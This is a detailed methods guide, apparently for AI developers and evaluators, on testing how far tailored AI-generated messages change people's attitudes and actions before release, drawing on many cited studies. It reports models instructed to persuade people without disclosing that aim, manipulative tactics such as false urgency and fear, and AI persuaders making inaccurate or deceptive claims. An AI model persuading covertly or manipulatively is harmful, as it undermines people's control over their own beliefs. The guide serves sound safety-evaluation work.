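# Measuring the persuasiveness of tailored AI-generated messages before release

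## What the test measures and the terms it uses

A persuasiveness test is an experiment that measures how much messages from an AI model change what people believe, favour or do. AI developers and outside evaluators run these tests because a model that changes opinions is as useful to fraudsters and propagandists as to health services and charities. Language models also make it cheap to write a different message for each recipient, using whatever the sender knows about that person, which was impractical with leaflets and television advertisements. The methods come mostly from social psychology and political science, where researchers ran experiments on persuasion for decades before language models existed.

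Before releasing a model, a hypothetical developer wants to know how far messages written for individual recipients shift support for a local transport levy, a yearly household charge that would pay for more buses. The developer recruits residents and asks each for their age, how they travel to work, and what they like or dislike about the levy. Each resident rates their support from 0 (firmly against) to 100 (firmly in favour). The model then writes each resident a message in favour of the levy, and the residents rate their support again after reading it. Their average rating rises from 48 to 55.

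### Why a change is not yet an effect

That 7-point rise is a before-and-after change, and the message may not have caused all of it. Some residents may have grown more supportive of the levy just from thinking about buses for the first time in months. Others may have guessed what the developer hoped to find and answered accordingly, which researchers call a demand effect. If the developer had recruited only opponents, a few would have given an unusually low first rating by chance, and their second ratings would have tended to rise even without a message, further distorting the result.

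Random assignment deals with most of this. Suppose the developer randomly assigns half the residents to read the levy message and the other half to read something of the same length on an unrelated subject. Both groups start with an average of 48. The levy group ends at 55 and the other group at 50. The persuasive effect is the difference between these final averages, which is 5 points. If residents chose what to read, keen bus users would be more likely to open the message about buses. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so apart from chance they differ only in what they read. It does not remove a demand effect that only the levy message causes.

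Each resident has two possible final ratings, Y(1) after reading the levy message and Y(0) after reading the unrelated text. The effect on that resident is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because each person reads only one of the two. The average persuasive effect is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone, and under random assignment the difference between the two groups' average ratings estimates it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) defines its main measure this way. An average effect of 5 points could mean that every resident moved by 5 points, or that one in ten moved by 50 while the rest did not move.

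A change in people's responses during a study is not always an effect of tailoring. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. Over that time, they felt closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent and useful. These measures rose just as much when the chatbot had no personal information, so in a study with only the tailored versions, the effect of repeated contact would have looked like an effect of tailoring.

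A before-and-after score can even get the ranking wrong. In a health task that Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 300 of 600 people moved at least halfway from their starting preference to full agreement with the model's side after a chat. That looks impressive until one sees that 315 of 546 did so after reading one-sided information cards, with no AI involved. (The cards were persuasive material in their own right, so the chat may well have had an effect compared with reading nothing.)

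The comparison group in an earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring model persuasiveness* (2024), could not show how far ratings of opinion claims would have drifted without a persuasive argument. The study scored each argument by subtracting people's first rating of a claim from their second. The comparison group read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings hardly moved. But people with half-formed views on a topic such as space ethics have much more reason to drift than people who are certain of a fact. The problem affects comparisons between two models' arguments less, because much the same drift enters both scores.

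A high correlation between first and second ratings doesn't show that the ratings stayed the same. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with language models, the correlation in the control group was 0.94, so people kept almost the same order from least to most supportive. But if every resident in the levy study drifted up by exactly 2 points, the correlation would be 1.

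### Points, standard deviations and shares of people

The plainest way to report an effect is in points on the scale that people used. Points do not travel well between studies, though. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies whose outcomes included five-point scales, a 101-point scale and a yes-or-no choice. To put these on a common footing, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's ratings spread around their average:

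effect in standard deviations = difference between group averages ÷ standard deviation of the ratings

If the levy ratings have a standard deviation of 25, the 5-point effect is 0.20 standard deviations (5 ÷ 25). None of the seven studies reported its effect in this form, so Hölbling and colleagues calculated it from the published averages and spreads.

The size of a standardised effect depends on which standard deviation the raw effect is divided by. In the five-day chatbot study, Akbulut and colleagues used the residual standard deviation, which is the spread their statistical model left unexplained. This is smaller than the full standard deviation, so it gives a larger standardised effect. Suppose that first and second levy ratings correlate at 0.94. After accounting for the first rating, the remaining spread is about 8.5 points instead of 25, and the same 5-point effect becomes 0.59 instead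 of 0.2. A reader who compares standardised effects across papers without checking the divisor can easily mistake a difference in calculation for a difference in how persuasive the models are.

The term "percentage points" can also mislead. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that elite competitive debaters moved people by 8.3 percentage points, compared with a group who chatted about a neutral topic, and that AI models moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. These figures are average shifts on a 0 to 100 agreement scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides.

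*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gives all three kinds of figure for one openly persuasive conversation about a universal basic income. The conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale, and shifted the share of people backing a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points towards the side the chatbot argued. How many people change sides depends on how many started close to the line between support and opposition. A shift of five points on the levy scale would convert many residents in a town where most people start at 48, but almost none in a town split between 10 and 90.

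### What a model can tailor to

A tailored message is one whose content a person or model wrote or chose using information about the recipient. In the levy case, the simplest information is demographic, so a retired resident without a car gets a message about daytime buses to the hospital. With a personality score, the model might stress novelty to one person and reliability to another, and with a measure of values it might argue from fairness or from thrift. Stated beliefs are more specific. A resident who wrote that the council wasted the last transport grant can get a reply about that grant. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) examines a further kind of tailoring, hidden adaptation to physiological signals.

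How the model gets its information about a person also matters. Akbulut and colleagues compared a chatbot given a summary of each person's intake survey answers with one given summaries of their earlier conversations. After five days, people in the survey group were more comfortable asking human experts for advice than people whose chatbot had no information about them. The conversation group showed no such difference. "Tailored" therefore covers several treatments, and a result for one may not hold for another.

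The effect of tailoring is harder to isolate in a conversation than in a one-off message. The model finishes a one-off message before the recipient reacts, so it can tailor the message only with information gathered beforehand. In a conversation, it can also use the recipient's replies. A chatbot that starts with no profile will get the detail about the wasted grant from the resident's first reply and can address it in its next message. Even the generic version of a conversation is therefore partly tailored by the end, so giving the model a profile at the start tests only what the profile adds to that tailoring.

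Conversations tend to persuade more than single messages. In the 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than reading a 200-word message from it, an advantage of 41 per cent. With GPT-4.5, the advantage was 3.60 points, or 52 per cent. Not all of this advantage should be attributed to responsiveness, because a conversation also delivers far more material. In the 2026 contest with debaters, restricting the AI to human-length replies at human writing speed reduced its effect by 4.2 points, although it could still respond to everything people wrote.

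### Persuasion, manipulation, efficacy and propensity

Authors use "persuasion" in different senses. Some reserve it for honest argument. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses it to cover both rational persuasion, which appeals to reasons and evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts in a way that weakens a person's control over their own thinking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead emphasizes influence without the target's "full awareness or understanding".

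The umbrella sense of "persuasion" suits measurement because a rating on a 0 to 100 scale doesn't show why it changed. One levy message might give the true cost per household and the new timetable, while another falsely claims that most of the street has already signed up, and both could move the rating by 5 points. The two methods are hard to separate afterwards because people and AI systems instructed to change minds usually mix them, as *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of AI persuasion and deception, points out. People also disagree about which methods count as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* gives the example of making someone feel guilty about what they would prefer to do, which may not be manipulative if the act really is seriously wrong.

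The distinction also doesn't fully separate harmful persuasion from harmless persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues note that rational persuasion can still end in harm, for instance when people lack important information. A separate question is whether the residents changed their views by the right amount, given the evidence in the message. Answering it requires Bayesian updating, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence.

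Evaluators score two properties of a model. Efficacy is how far the model changes people's beliefs or actions, and propensity is how often it uses manipulative tactics, such as false urgency or appeals to fear. Measuring efficacy requires human participants and a comparison group, but an evaluator can estimate propensity from transcripts by counting the replies that contain a listed tactic. Neither measure can substitute for the other, since a model might persuade nobody despite using fear in half its messages, or persuade many residents with accurate bus timetables. In the Google DeepMind studies of manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict success. *The AI's Poker Face* reports that conversations with models shifted people's opinions even when the models had no explicit instruction to persuade.

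"Propensity" has a second meaning in this literature. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, by Kowal, Timm and colleagues, uses it for how readily a model complies when asked to persuade, including on plainly harmful subjects. A model could refuse nearly all such requests and still be highly persuasive when it accepts one.

### Three questions for a test before release

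The developer of the levy model could be asking any of three things, and each needs its own comparison.

To test whether the model persuades people, the developer compares residents who read the model's messages with residents who read something unrelated. In the example, the difference is 5 points.

To find out whether tailoring adds anything, the developer needs a further group that reads a generic message for the levy from the same model. If this group's average ends at 54, the generic message adds 4 points and tailoring adds only 1 more. Studies often leave this group out. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), every group that read persuasive text from a model read a tailored version, and only the control group read untailored, neutral text. Such a design can show that the messages persuade, but it can't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect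 of reading any argument at all.

In studies that compare tailored messages with generic ones, the added effect of tailoring has often been small or inconsistent. Hackenburg and colleagues found an average added effect of 0.43 points across three methods of tailoring in their 2025 experiments. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested appeals for donations and found that demographic tailoring raised more money than generic appeals in one study but not in the other.

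Showing that the effect would occur in use requires a different kind of evidence. Velez and colleagues point out that outside a survey, a persuasive message must both reach people and win their acceptance. A survey experiment guarantees that the message reaches people, because it pays them to read it. If only one resident in ten would open the levy message at home, an effect of 5 points on readers becomes half a point averaged over everyone on the mailing list, even assuming that people read as attentively at home as they do when paid. Recruiting more participants gives a more precise estimate of the effect on people who read the message, but does not show how many people would read it.

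The difference can be large. Velez and colleagues ran a chatbot that argued against its users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of what a single openly persuasive conversation achieved with people from the same pool. The topic never came up for four in ten of the users the chatbot was meant to influence. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reach, because the chatbot's asides were also much shorter than the open conversation. A campaign that sends messages straight to people's phones would also face different obstacles. In principle, a test could also underestimate persuasion, because people may trust an assistant they know well more than an unfamiliar one in a survey, and the assistant can repeat its arguments for months.

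A developer can gather some of this evidence before release, but only by letting people use the model for their own purposes and recording the messages they receive. Velez and colleagues had to build a complete chatbot service to do this, and still paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week.

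## Choosing the outcome: ratings, beliefs, attitudes or actions

In the levy experiment, residents rated their support for the levy from 0 to 100. The developer could instead have asked how persuasive they found the message or how likely they thought the levy was to shorten bus waits, or invited them to sign a petition supporting the levy. Researchers studying AI persuasion have used all four kinds of outcome, and the ranking of messages can depend on which one is used.

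### Ratings of the message

Asking readers how convincing a message was is easy because they answer only once, after reading. The developer can then compare two drafts without measuring anyone's opinion on the issue. Communication researchers call this rating perceived message effectiveness, and designers of health campaigns have often used it to choose between advertisements. Matz and colleagues relied largely on such ratings in their studies of tailored messages.

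The ratings poorly predict which of two messages will be more effective. In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages that had both ratings and measured effects. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58 per cent of the pairs, which was not significantly better than chance.

Ratings had looked more useful than this because they do correlate with people's attitudes. In *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) found a correlation of 0.41 between ratings and attitudes across 40 cases, and took it as support for testing messages this way. But that correlation is across people, and a developer choosing between messages needs to know whether the messages with higher ratings also have more effect on attitudes.

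Suppose three residents read message A, rate its persuasiveness at 60, 70 and 80, and end with levy support of 50, 60 and 70. Three others read message B, rate it at 50, 60 and 70, and end with support of 60, 70 and 80. Across the six residents, the correlation between ratings and support is 0.45. But message A has the higher average rating (70 against 60) and the lower average support (60 against 70), so a developer who went by the ratings would choose the wrong message. A positive correlation across people can arise because residents who already like the levy find any message for it convincing. O'Keefe found an average correlation across messages of about −0.05 in 35 studies.

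Impressions of a chatbot can likewise fail to match its effects. *Sensed but Not Told* cites experiments on charitable giving in which varying a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but produced no consistent change in donations. Pooled results can also hide which outcome was measured. Two of the twelve estimates in the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues are ratings of perceived effectiveness, which they classed as attitudes.

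Ratings are more useful for working out why a message had an effect. In their 2026 contest between AI and expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues tested the AI when it was held to human length and speed. People's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points, while their sense of being understood fell by only 6.8. That fits the explanation that the AI persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information. But participants were bad judges of whether the information was true. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

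### Stated probabilities and attitudes

A stated probability is how likely a person says a claim is to be true. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible, and a model restated it in a standard form. People then rated their confidence that the statement was true, from 0 to 100 per cent, before and after an AI argued against it.

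For the levy, the claim might be that average waits for a bus would fall by at least five minutes within two years. This will turn out true or false, so an evaluator can check whether a message moved people towards the truth and compare the shift with the one expected under Bayesian updating. Support for the levy has no correct value in this sense, and a resident may accept that waits would fall but still think the charge is too high.

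If the statement people rate includes the evidence they gave, a lower rating might mean only that they no longer accept that evidence but still believe the theory. Costello and colleagues therefore had the model leave the evidence out of the statement for some participants, and took the first rating from others before they had spelled out their evidence. Belief still fell with either change. They analysed only people whose first rating was 50 or above, so some fall was likely even without persuasion. To account for this, their second experiment had a control group who chatted about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

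Attitude scales record how far people favour something, and most experiments on political persuasion use them. Nearly everyone can answer, and researchers can detect shifts too small to change a yes-or-no choice. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders, including experts, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human. In the three experiments on attitudes, they averaged answers to three 0 to 100 items about a UK policy. Compared with a neutral chat, ordinary online workers moved people by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2. AI beat these groups by 8.2, 5.9 and 5.6 points respectively. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a human, depending on the group.

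These results support claims about people's opinions but not about their later actions, and asking people what they intend to do is only a partial substitute for observing what they do. In the US experiment in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Candidate preference moved mostly among people who opposed the chatbot's candidate, whereas the stated likelihood of voting rose mostly among those who already supported that candidate.

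Answers to the voting question also had little room to rise, because at least half of each candidate's supporters had already put their likelihood of voting at 100 per cent. Among Harris supporters below 100, those who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot ended 5.2 points higher than those who talked with the pro-Trump one. Among those already at 100, the gap was 0.5 points. A developer can avoid this problem by trying the question on a small sample first and checking that answers do not bunch at one end.

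### Petitions and donations

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with UK adults, with 8,000 and 9,950 responses. Each participant was randomly assigned one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Most participants then talked with a model that was instructed to persuade them to sign the petition and not to reveal that aim, while a control group talked with a model about a neutral topic. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation and submitted the form.

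The conversations raised the petition-signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The first experiment also measured three other actions. People gave 4.9 points more of a study bonus to the organisation behind the petition, and were 11.3 points more likely to let it keep money they had raised when offered another charity. They clicked a button to raise money slightly more often, but that effect was no longer significant when the child poverty petition was excluded.

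Attitude change did not predict petition signing. Hackenburg and colleagues compared each treatment's effect on support for the petition with its effect on signing. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither was distinguishable from zero. Ratings of perceived effectiveness also fail this comparison across treatments, which bears on whether a developer can use attitudes to rank models or prompts by how well they get people to act.

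The two correlations are weak evidence by themselves. With only eight strategies, an observed correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which left little variation to predict.

In the first experiment, models told to argue from facts about the issue increased support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for models given other prompts, yet the two groups of models had almost the same effect on signing. In the second, the factual strategy was among the best of the eight at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures. The messages changed attitudes mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, and affected signing mainly among those who did. A levy supporter who already rates the levy at 90 can't move much higher on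 the scale, but a message saying that the petition closes on Friday could still get them to sign.

By contrast, O'Keefe's *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) drew on 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message, and concluded that the relative effectiveness of messages was "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. This evidence is far broader than two experiments, though it predates persuasive conversations with current models. Attitudes may be good enough for choosing between two versions of an argument, but they are riskier for comparing an argument with a direct appeal to act, which several of the petition strategies used. In either case, the size of an effect on attitudes does not establish the size of the effect on behaviour.

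Donations are a second test of action. In the last experiment of the expert contest, 2,888 people talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI about a neutral topic. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 per cent of the bonus and the AI by 21.3 per cent, a difference of nearly 15p per person. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of people who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and that the AI's donors gave more on average. The comparison of average gifts among donors is harder to interpret, because the AI's donors included people the canvassers might not have persuaded to give. Averaging over everyone, with non-donors counted as zero, avoids that problem.

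Both kinds of action required little of participants, since a signature took a few moments and the donated money was a bonus from the researchers. The results show that a model can move people from agreeing to doing something small, but not that it could persuade someone to give £100 of their own savings.

### Measuring again later

Measuring persuasion immediately after people read a message cannot show whether a change of mind will last. The best time for a second measurement depends on the use that concerns the developer. If residents will vote on the levy four weeks after the messages go out, the developer should ask the same question again after four weeks. The invitation should describe the follow-up neutrally, for example as a survey on local services, so that it does not remind people of the message.

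The control group has to answer again too. Suppose that average support right after reading is 55 in the levy group and 50 in the control group, and that a month later it is 53 and 51. The share of the effect that persists is:

share persisting = effect at follow-up ÷ immediate effect

This gives 2 ÷ 5, or 40 per cent. Without the control group, the developer would see the levy group rise 7 points from 48 and remain 5 points up a month later, and would calculate 5 ÷ 7, or 71 per cent. Both effects should come only from people who answered both times, because a change in who answers can otherwise look like a change in opinion.

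An effect can still be detectable at follow-up even if it has partly faded. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) tests separately for a remaining effect, by comparing each group with the control group two weeks later, and for fading, by comparing how much their attitudes changed in between. A study can fail to detect fading because it is too small. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that 102 per cent of an effect on intellectual humility remained after 14 days, in a study of 400 people. The effect was 0.187 scale points, and the 95 per cent interval for the amount lost extended to 0.091, so the data are also compatible with a loss of nearly half the effect.

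Small samples can make an effect seem to grow over time. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), which had about 50 participants, the gap between the persuasive and neutral chatbots on an index of persuasion rose from 0.107 right after the conversation to 0.128 two weeks later. The later gap was barely statistically significant, so the increase could easily be noise.

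Dropout can also bias the comparison. If opponents who disliked the levy message skip the second survey, the levy group will look more persuaded than it is. Equal return rates make this less likely but don't rule it out, because different kinds of people may have left each group. A developer can give more weight to remaining participants who resemble those who left, for example in age and first rating, but this corrects only for characteristics the developer measured.

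Lee bounds are a stricter check that shows how much unequal dropout could affect the result. If 80 per cent of the levy group return and only 76 per cent of the control group, the developer removes 5 per cent of the levy group's answers to make the rates equal. Removing the highest ratings gives a low estimate of the effect, and removing the lowest gives a high one. The method assumes that being in the levy group made some people more likely to return and nobody less likely. A developer can also fill in the missing answers pessimistically, by assuming that everyone who dropped out went back to their original opinion.

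### How long the effects of AI conversations last

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) was the first study to suggest that AI persuasion could last. A conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, averaging about eight minutes, reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 16.8 points more than a conversation on a neutral topic. Participants' belief had not changed significantly 10 days or two months after the conversation. The estimated change by two months was 0.03 points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 2.3 points either way, so this study, unlike the one on humility, can rule out a large loss. Under the pessimistic assumption that the 14 per cent who did not complete the follow-up had returned to their starting belief, an effect of 12.7 points remained.

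In later experiments on political attitudes, the effects faded much more. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that roughly one third of the effect remained after a month in the US election experiment, where the immediate effect was only about 2 to 3 points.

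Effects on feelings towards political opponents faded faster still. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats felt warmer towards Republicans after chatting for five minutes with a bot about how Republicans think about environmental policy. Most of that effect had gone a week later, leaving about 0.15 standard deviations. Dropout probably doesn't explain the decline, since 84 per cent of the 1,104 participants returned and the return rate did not differ between the groups.

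The longest follow-up comes from the contest with expert persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 participants rate the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14 per cent of its original size. The interval around the later figure was 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 3 to 26 per cent. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The AI's lead remained under both reweighting and bounds for dropout, although the team had not preregistered the follow-up (published a plan for it in advance). The AI's remaining effect is small, but a wish to please the researchers during the original study would not easily explain it.

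It is unclear why the effect on conspiracy beliefs faded so much less. A person who learns that a piece of evidence is false may have little reason to return to it, while people keep hearing new arguments about taxes and immigration in the news. But the experiments differed in their models, participants and delays, so comparing them cannot show whether this explanation is right. A developer should not assume that the two-month result for conspiracy theories applies to a policy like the levy.

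A one-off action can matter even if the persuasion behind it fades within days. When the donation participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave, but the charity still had the money from the first round. Similarly, signatures stay on a petition after the signers have lost interest.

### Naming one primary outcome

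A developer who measures six outcomes and reports whichever one moved will often find an apparent effect by chance. If the outcomes were independent and the messages did nothing, the chance that at least one would reach the usual 5 per cent threshold would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 per cent. Choosing one primary outcome before collecting data prevents this. The developer can still report the others as secondary outcomes, but cannot make one of them primary later because its result is more convenient.

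The outcome should match the claim the developer wants to make when deciding on release. If the claim is that the model can lead people to believe something false, the outcome should be participants' stated probability that the falsehood is true. If the claim is about opinion, an attitude scale is suitable. If it is about behaviour, the outcome should be a real action, or the closest one that is practical to measure. A rating of how persuasive the message seemed is not a suitable primary outcome for any of these claims.

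In the levy case, the developer wants to know how much tailored messages shift support, so the primary outcome is the 0 to 100 support rating right after reading. The analysis compares residents assigned to the levy message with those assigned to the unrelated text. The written plan fixes the wording of the question, the timing and the comparison. Signing a real petition to the council and the support rating a month later are secondary outcomes. If support rises by 5 points but signatures do not, the developer can say that the messages changed opinions, but not that they got people to act.

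If the developer were instead worried that someone could use the model to flood the council with signatures, signing would be the primary outcome. The developer would then need to recruit many existing supporters, because most of the people whom the petition conversations moved to sign were already supporters. If the worry were a vote in a month's time, the later rating would be the primary outcome, and the experiment would have to be much larger. The number of participants needed is proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so if only 40 per cent of the effect remained by then, the developer would need about six times as many residents to detect it equally reliably, plus enough to replace those who drop out.

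## Building the randomised experiment

The levy developer has chosen residents' support for the levy right after reading as the primary outcome. They must now decide what the control group receives, whether to ask residents to rate their support before reading as well, how many messages and issues to cover, and how many people to recruit.

### What the control group receives

The meaning of a persuasive effect depends on the comparison group. If residents who read the levy messages end with an average support of 55, four different control groups might give these results:

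| Control group receives | Its average support | Difference | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 49 | 6 | What changes if the messages go out at all? |
| Unrelated text or chat | 50 | 5 | What does the content about the levy change? |
| Static information, such as a council fact sheet | 52 | 3 | What does the model add to the plain facts? |
| A campaigner's letter | 54 | 1 | Does the model persuade more than a person doing the same job? |

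A control group that receives no message is suitable for deciding whether to send the messages. But some of the 6 points could then come from the effort of reading anything at all. Giving the control group an unrelated text of the same length removes that difference. When the treatment is a tailored conversation, the control group can chat with the same model about a neutral topic, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments. If any friendly chat makes people more agreeable, both groups will be affected.

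The fact sheet and the letter cannot replace the unrelated text, because they may persuade people too. (Static information, such as Google DeepMind's cards, can also serve as a baseline for release decisions.)

Including human-written material in the experiment shows whether a model is more persuasive than what campaigns can already produce. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, randomly assigned people to watch an unrelated video, watch a campaign advertisement or talk with a chatbot about college tuition for illegal immigrants. The advertisement raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3 on average. This comparison is useful to a campaign choosing between the two, but it doesn't isolate the difference between human and AI authors, because the advertisement lasted 30 to 60 seconds,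 while the chatbot typically wrote 614 words and could respond to objections. Isolating authorship would require human and AI messages of the same length and format.

The same experiment had no human comparison on its second issue, the minimum wage, because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. Chen and colleagues moved everyone assigned to see the advertisement into the control group. This kept the random assignment intact because the fault affected the whole group. If the page had failed only in some browsers, moving just the people who used those browsers would have made the groups differ.

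The human benchmark came from an earlier experiment. Its estimate was 9.7 points, but reweighting it to match the new participants lowered it to 5.9. The chatbots' 13.6 points exceeded both figures, but if the results had been closer, the conclusion could have depended on the reweighting. Randomly assigning some participants to the human message in the same experiment avoids this problem.

None of these controls isolates the effect of tailoring. Isolating it requires a comparison group that receives a generic message from the same model, and preferably a second group that receives messages tailored to other people (a shuffled-profile control).

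### Measuring support before and after

Random assignment makes the groups comparable without a first rating, but taking one makes the estimated effect more precise. A resident who starts at 10 will probably end near 10 whichever text they read, so much of the spread in final ratings comes from differences that existed before anyone read a message. The developer can remove this part of the spread by adjusting for the first rating in a regression, a method called analysis of covariance. If the two ratings have a correlation of r, the remaining share of the variance is 1 − r², which is 36 per cent when r = 0.8.

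Subtracting the first rating from the second is a common but less precise alternative. When both ratings have the same spread and their correlation is r, subtraction leaves 2(1 − r) of the second rating's variance, which is 40 per cent at r = 0.8. At r = 0.4 it leaves 120 per cent, so ignoring the first rating would be more precise than subtracting it.

Many researchers have avoided measuring opinions before the message for fear of altering its effect. Residents who have just rated the levy at 30 might stick to 30 to seem consistent, or might notice the repeated question and guess the purpose of the study. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared experimental designs in six studies. The designs with repeated measurement generally gave the same results as the standard design, but with much greater precision.

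In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran a larger test. They repeated six classic political experiments on 13,163 Americans and randomly varied whether people answered the question once or twice. Asking twice shrank the estimated effects by 20 per cent on average (95 per cent interval 11.5 to 28.5 per cent). It also roughly halved the standard error, which measures how much an estimate varies by chance. Putting more questions between the two measurements did not reduce the shrinkage.

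Pressure to be consistent may explain the shrinkage. The shrinkage was 54 per cent among people who correctly reported whether their answer had changed, and 2 per cent among the rest. But Jordan and colleagues asked this question after the treatment, and the treatment affected how accurately people answered, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Their treatments were also short pieces of information or changes of wording, so the figure of 20 per cent may not apply to a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot.

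Asking for a first rating makes the estimate more precise but can distort it, so the better choice depends on the size of the study. Suppose the levy messages have a true effect of 5 points and asking first shrinks it to 4. With 141 residents per group, the typical error, combining bias and chance, is about 2.0 points with the first rating and 3.0 without it. With 2,000 per group, it is 1.1 points with the first rating and 0.8 without. The two designs have the same typical error at about 800 per group. In a safety test, the direction of the bias also matters, because shrinkage makes a model look less persuasive than it is. A developer running a large study can randomly omit the first rating for some residents in every group and compare the results.

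A first rating also lets the developer look at opponents separately, though their before-and-after change is partly regression to the mean.

Showing every resident both texts in random order, with a rating after each, is another way to gain precision, but it works badly for persuasion because the effect of the levy message can last into the second rating. For example, the half of residents who read the levy message first might rate their support at 55 on average, and still give 55 after the unrelated text, while the other half give 50 after the unrelated text and then 55 after the levy message. The difference between the groups is 5 points in the first round and zero in the second, so averaging the rounds gives 2.5, half the true effect.

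Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, prove that the averaged estimate is right only if the first text's average influence on the second rating is the same in both orders. A levy message that works will almost always break that condition. They also show that the usual test for such carryover has less power than the test for the effect, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that the condition holds. The first round is still a valid experiment, so the developer can analyse it alone.

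### Sampling messages and issues

If the developer shows one generic levy message to 1,000 residents and an unrelated text to another 1,000, the result is a precise estimate for that message. The model could have written a better or worse one, however, and an estimate for the model has to allow for that:

standard error for the model = √(variance between messages ÷ number of messages + chance variance from people)

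Suppose the true effects of a model's messages have a standard deviation of 3 points, and an experiment testing one message estimates an effect of 5 points. With 1,000 residents per group and an initial rating from each resident, the variance due to chance differences between people is about 0.45. The 95 per cent interval for that message's effect is about 1.3 points either way. The interval for the average effect of the model's messages is 6.0 points either way, so it includes zero. Recruiting more residents would barely narrow this second interval, but dividing the same 1,000 residents among 30 messages would narrow it to about 1.7 points either way.

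Tailored messages solve part of this problem. Each resident receives a different text, so the variation between residents already includes the variation between texts. But all the texts are still about the same levy and come from the same set of instructions.

Effects can differ a great deal between issues. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, chatbots moved 20.3 per cent of people on tuition and 13.6 per cent on the minimum wage, net of the control groups. The 6.7-point gap is about six times its standard error. The experiment had 12,988 participants but only two issues, so it is much stronger evidence about those issues than about political persuasion in general. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues covered 707 issues.

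A test on a single issue may miss arguments that the model would use on other issues. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that an AI persuader's use of content strategies varied strongly between questions, while its use of social strategies and deception hardly varied.

The instruction given to the chatbots can also change how models rank, so a ranking based on one instruction may not hold under another. Chen and colleagues told half the chatbots simply to persuade and the other half to rely on information. GPT-4.1 ranked second of four models with the plain instruction, at 17.1 points, and last with the informational one, at 12.7.

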